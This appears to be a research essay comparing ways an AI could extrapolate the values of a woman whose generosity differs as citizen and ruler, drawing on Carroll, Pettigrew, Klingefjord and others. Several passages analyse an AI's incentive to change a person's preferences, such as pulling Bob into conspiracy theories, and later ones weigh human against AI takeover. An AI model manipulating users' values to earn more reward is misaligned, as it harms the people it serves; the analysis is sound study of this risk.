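A designer could extrapolate someone whose values vary with her power by requiring her earlier and present selves to agree, treating one self as the real one, choosing between them by situation, or averaging them. To compare these designs, suppose a woman has 100 units of food to share with strangers. As a private citizen she would give away 50, and as a ruler she would give away 10. She knows the same facts in both positions and nobody can reward or punish her, so we can assume for now that the difference lies in her values. An AI has to decide on her behalf how many units the strangers get.

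| Design | How it works | What the strangers get | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | Treats one answer as her values and the other as an error | 50 or 10, depending on when the AI measures her | Her choices at one time, and a theory of which choices are mistakes |
| Map | Stores an answer for each situation and applies the one for the situation that the outcome will create | 50 if she will be a citizen, 10 if she will be a ruler | Her values in every situation she might end up in |
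| Weights | Averages the two selves | 38, with 0.7 for the citizen and 0.3 for the ruler | Both selves' values on a common scale, and the weights |
| Agreement | Adopts only a rule that both selves endorse for all situations | Possibly nothing, if they can't agree | What each self wants for the other's situation as well as her own |

### Treating one answer as a mistake

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most AI training already assumes people's preferences never change. To show what can go wrong, they model a person as having a state *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and write *R*_*θ* for the scores she would give an AI's actions while in that state. They then compare eight objectives that an AI might pursue when *θ* can change. One of these, the fixed-values design, is to measure her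 scores at the start and follow them from then on.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. An AI that measures Bob's preferences now won't show him any, but one that first measures them after he has become a conspiracy theorist will keep showing him the theories, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. They call this lock-in. An AI that measured our ruler's preferences would likewise go on giving strangers 10 units even if she later retired and wished they had more.

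Measuring people's values early also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that anchoring someone to her current values may keep her from experiences that often change people's values. An AI that always followed the values she held as a citizen would ignore any change in them while she was in office, whether or not power had corrupted her.

Carroll and colleagues put CEV in a similar category, because it treats one idealised set of values as the correct standard. They see nothing wrong with this if the standard leads to good behaviour, but they think identifying such a standard requires a moral judgement.

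The easiest way to manipulate this design is to choose when the AI measures her. Her allies will want it to measure her after she takes office, and the strangers will want it done before. Pooling observations from different times doesn't solve the problem. If the AI saw her share food once as a citizen and nine times as a ruler, and treated the variation as random error, it would settle on an average of 14. She could bring that figure closer to 10 just by staying in office and sharing food more often.

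### Keeping a map of situations

With a map, the designer doesn't have to call either answer a mistake. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built something similar from the values of real people. They define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. They think people often disagree about values because they live in different contexts.

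In their trial, a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an AI should consider when it answers hard questions, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. Participants then read stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, and judged whether those people had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value was fairly placed on it.

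The trial didn't cover how people's values change when they gain power. But under this method, if our ruler said that holding power had taught her to worry less about strangers, other people would decide whether that was wisdom. The AI would then follow their view of what she should value, which may not be hers. Klingefjord and colleagues also expect that some questions are about who wins and who loses. Participants' judgements on those questions might run in a circle, with A judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The method has no answer in such cases, and many questions about power may be like this.

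The map must include the values the woman would have as a ruler before she has ruled. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning such entries from people who are already in the relevant state, on the assumption that people in the same state share the same values. That assumption is doubtful for rulers, because people who reach high office may differ from others to begin with, so an entry learned from them might not describe the values she would have.

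A more serious problem is that the AI's own decision determines which entry applies. Suppose the AI can either keep her in office or help her retire. She will approve if it keeps her in office and gives strangers 10 units, and she will also approve if it helps her retire and gives them 50. The map doesn't show which is better, and the AI has a reason to choose the situation in which her values would be easier to satisfy.

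In each round of Bob's example, ordinary Bob gives the AI 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories, while converted Bob gives it 100 for showing them. Over two rounds, the AI earns 20 points by leaving him alone and 0 by converting him. Over three rounds, it earns 30 by leaving him alone and 100 by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple model where the change is permanent, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change the person's values if it can earn more on average from the new ones.

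Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a more ordinary case. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. Police work allows little independence, which would frustrate her as she is now, but people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job would suit her today. Someone using the map would advise her to join the police because she would become a person who liked the work.

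Anyone who can change the woman's situation can also change the entry that applies. A general who wanted strangers to get less food would only have to keep her in office. Asking her afterwards wouldn't expose the manipulation. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

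### Sorting good changes from bad ones

Some ways of changing a person seem welcome. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she will want it to. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the scores can recommend both. A formula that uses only the map would likewise have to treat the reformer who came to love office and the prisoner who came to want more after his release the same way.

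A designer could therefore mark each entry on the map by whether it came from a good or a bad kind of change. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that people's values really do change, and that a person may replace a value, add a new one, or refine an existing one. The next essay in the series argues that some changes are legitimate and others aren't.

Ammann counts something as a real change in values only if it shows in how a person reasons and acts, and only if the person could have developed differently. Someone who acts against their values at gunpoint hasn't changed their values. If a development was bound to happen, Ammann thinks it may be better described as a fixed value unfolding.

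Under that last condition, if everyone who took office went from giving strangers 50 to giving them 10, whatever they experienced there, the drop wouldn't count as a change in values by Ammann's test. Their value would always have been to give 50 when weak and 10 when strong. But if rulers who kept hearing from strangers went on giving 50, the drop in other rulers would be a real change, and we could ask whether its cause was legitimate. A test for illegitimate change would therefore miss a conditional strategy that never varied, even though strangers would get just as little as they would after a real change.

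### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew has struggled for years over whether to adopt a child, partly because he thinks parenthood might change what he cares about. His general solution is to treat a person as a group of selves and choose by a weighted average of their values. Let *u*₁(*x*) be how good the citizen thinks it is for strangers to get *x* units, and *u*₂(*x*) how good the ruler thinks it is. If the citizen has weight *w*, the AI chooses the *x* that maximises

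*w* · *u*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · *u*₂(*x*)

If each self's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between *x* and the amount she wants, the best *x* is the weighted average of the two amounts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38. But if dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance, the best *x* is 50, because each unit the AI moves from 50 towards 10 adds 0.7 to the weighted total dissatisfaction and removes only 0.3. In that case, whichever self has more than half the weight gets exactly the amount she wants.

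The AI also has to measure both selves' dissatisfaction on the same scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. If the ruler minded every departure from her wishes twice as much as the citizen did, the squared version would give about 32 instead of 38.

It is also unclear how to set the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that in Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, partly because people can reasonably give more weight to selves who resemble their present one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By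 the same reasoning, Fernanda should choose the portraits. Burri thinks we could reasonably give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this.

Favouring the present self also makes the result depend again on when the AI consults the person. If the present self always gets a weight of 0.7, an AI that consults the citizen will choose 38, while an AI that consults the ruler will choose 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22. This shrinks the gap from 40 to 16. To remove the gap entirely, the designer has to set the weights without regard to which self is present. For example, weights of 0.5 each lead to 30 whichever self the AI consults.

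Pettigrew also thinks people should give some weight to their past selves' values if they now justly benefit from sacrifices those selves made. This would give the citizen's values some weight if she gave up years of her life to win the office that the ruler now enjoys.

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging values because people's values often improve as they understand more, and an average pulls the improved values towards the old ones. The average of 38 would be too high if the ruler gave less because she had learned something, and too low if she gave less because power had corrupted her. Averaging makes more sense as a hedge for a designer who doesn't know which is true. The weight of 0.7 would then be the designer's probability that the citizen is right.

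Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A ruler who knew the formula could claim to want strangers to have nothing, and the result would fall from 38 to 35. If the AI let her claim to want to take 83 units from them, the result would be about 10, which is what she really wanted. Exaggerating wouldn't help her if dissatisfaction grew in proportion to distance, because the citizen's larger weight would keep the result at 50 whatever she claimed.

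### Acting only on what every self accepts

An agreement rule needs no weights. The designer asks each version of the woman what the AI should do in every situation, including situations that version isn't in. If the citizen thinks she should give 50 even as a ruler, and the ruler thinks she should give 10 even in private life, they won't agree on any rule.

Another woman might give the same amounts, but her citizen and ruler selves might agree on them. As a citizen, she might think rulers should give only 10, perhaps because a government needs reserves, and as a ruler she might still think citizens should give 50. Both selves would then endorse the map's answers. The two women behave identically, so the designer can tell them apart only by asking each self what the other should give.

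There is little evidence about which kind of person is more common. Bendahan and colleagues, for example, asked participants about their standards before giving some of them power, but not afterward.

Carroll and colleagues propose a less demanding rule. The AI may take an action if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as what would have happened without the AI. Among such actions, it picks one whose result couldn't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In our example, the result depends on how much the strangers would have received without the AI. The table assumes that each self prefers whichever share is closest to the one she wants.

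| Strangers' share without the AI | Shares the citizen accepts | Shares the ruler accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 10 only | 10 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 0 to 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 only | 0 to 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 0 to 60 | 40 to 50 |

Any share between 10 and 50 stays where it is, because one self would object to raising it and the other to lowering it. A ruler who expected such an AI therefore has reason to cut the strangers' share to 10 the day before it starts work. Each version of her has a veto, so whoever decides which versions to include can also block changes. For example, if strangers would get nothing by default, including one version who wants them to have nothing keeps it that way.

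Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight objectives either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a general theory to help friends whose wishes change.

### Whether fixed values are enough

So far we have assumed that the woman gives 50 units as a citizen and 10 as a ruler because her values differ. The fixed-values design looks much better if her values stay the same and an incentive effect explains the gap. For example, she might care about strangers enough to give them 10 units for their own sake, and give another 40 as a citizen because she may need their help one day. Or she might always want to give 50, but have to spend 40 of it on her generals when she is a ruler.

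If the model of her circumstances included her need for help or her generals' demands, one set of values would predict both amounts. A map that recorded 50 and 10 as separate values would give the wrong explanation. It would also hide that, leaving the incentives aside, her values support giving 10 in the first story and 50 in the second. To find out which story is true, researchers could let the citizen give anonymously, so that nobody could repay her, and pay the ruler's generals from another source.

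The dictator games give this view some support, since a leader with fixed attitudes to fairness and norms could have made the same choices in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment. False beliefs could produce a similar gap. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a change of belief a change in what someone wants, but they accept that current methods can't fully separate the two. A map made with those methods could therefore record a belief that a ruler got from her aides as one of her values.

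A map can also record noise as value. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who were asked, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When the same pair of patients came up again, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often for difficult pairs, although nobody had gained any power in the meantime.

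Suppose a woman's values never change, but she departs from her usual answer to a question 15% of the time. If we ask her the same question once before she takes office and once afterwards, her two answers will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26). A map would record each of those differences as an effect of power. More detailed maps need even more data. If a map describes situations by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether she faces re-election, it has 1,024 entries, and nobody will observe her in most of those situations.

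Keswani and colleagues don't think all the changes they saw were noise. Some participants relied on fewer considerations over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Their choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The dispute is partly about how to write the problem down. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has decided how to score every possible course of events, she can rewrite a problem with changing values as one with fixed values. She treats the person's past and present states as part of the circumstances, so "give 50 as a citizen and 10 as a ruler" becomes a single fixed value. But to assign the scores, she must already have decided which self should judge each outcome, so the rewriting doesn't help her decide.

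The argument for fixed values is more convincing as advice about where to start than as a claim about human nature. A designer should first model incentives and information, and add an entry to the map only if they leave a difference too large to be noise. But as Ammann points out, nobody begins life with a view on every situation she will ever face. A citizen who has never thought about which prisoners a president should pardon may have no existing value that would show once she took office. If she first forms one as president, having power may affect what she comes to value.

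### One person's values or everyone's

The result also depends on whose values the AI extrapolates. Someone who seized power with an AI's help might have it extrapolate only her own. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others).

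One way to picture this is to rank everyone by how good their values are and suppose that only people below a certain line would seize power. Davidson thinks this isn't quite right, because willingness to seize power depends more on whether someone respects the law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. He uses this to argue that an AI takeover would be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. The same reasoning applies to some extent to people, although he thinks selection among them could be very strong. Overall, he leans towards thinking a takeover by a person would be worse than one by an AI.

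Davidson also sees a reason for hope, because many people with dark traits hurt others to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to. This is close to Herd's claim that secure power would improve most people. But Davidson also worries about revenge and sadism, and abundance wouldn't necessarily remove either.

If he is right about selection, correcting for the effects of power isn't enough. Suppose a typical person would give strangers 50 units as a citizen and 10 as a ruler, while the kind of person who seizes power would give 20 as a citizen and 4 as a ruler. A designer who perfectly removed the effects of power from the second person's values would still get only 20.

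Including more people dilutes whatever is peculiar to one of them. If 99 citizens would give 50 and one ruler would give 10, the average is 49.6. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that everyone shares. If person *i* would give 50 − *c* − *d*ᵢ, where *c* is the shared shift and *d*ᵢ is her own, the average for *N* people is

50 − *c* − (*d*₁ + … + *d*_*N*)/*N*

As *N* grows, each person's own shift has less effect on the average, but *c* stays the same. Among the eight billion people in CEV, one president's love of power would hardly matter. But if the extrapolation made everyone so much more capable than real people that they all went from giving 50 to giving 10, the average would be 10 no matter how many people were included.

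People may also share a shift because of how they were selected. The ten members of a junta were all willing to join a coup, so averaging their values removes only their differences from one another. Adding ten more officers from the same conspiracy to the average wouldn't help much, but adding ten people who refused to join would.

Including everyone alive may even shift all their values in the same direction. Each person would have almost no power over the other eight billion, but together they would decide for animals and future generations, who have no say. If power makes people care less about those who can't resist them, everyone included might care too little about those groups.

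A designer would have to vary the conditions as well as the people to detect a shared shift. She could run the extrapolation twice, making everyone vastly more capable than the real people they were deciding for in one run and only slightly more capable in the other. If the answers were 10 and 40, she would know the conditions mattered but would still have to decide which answer to use.
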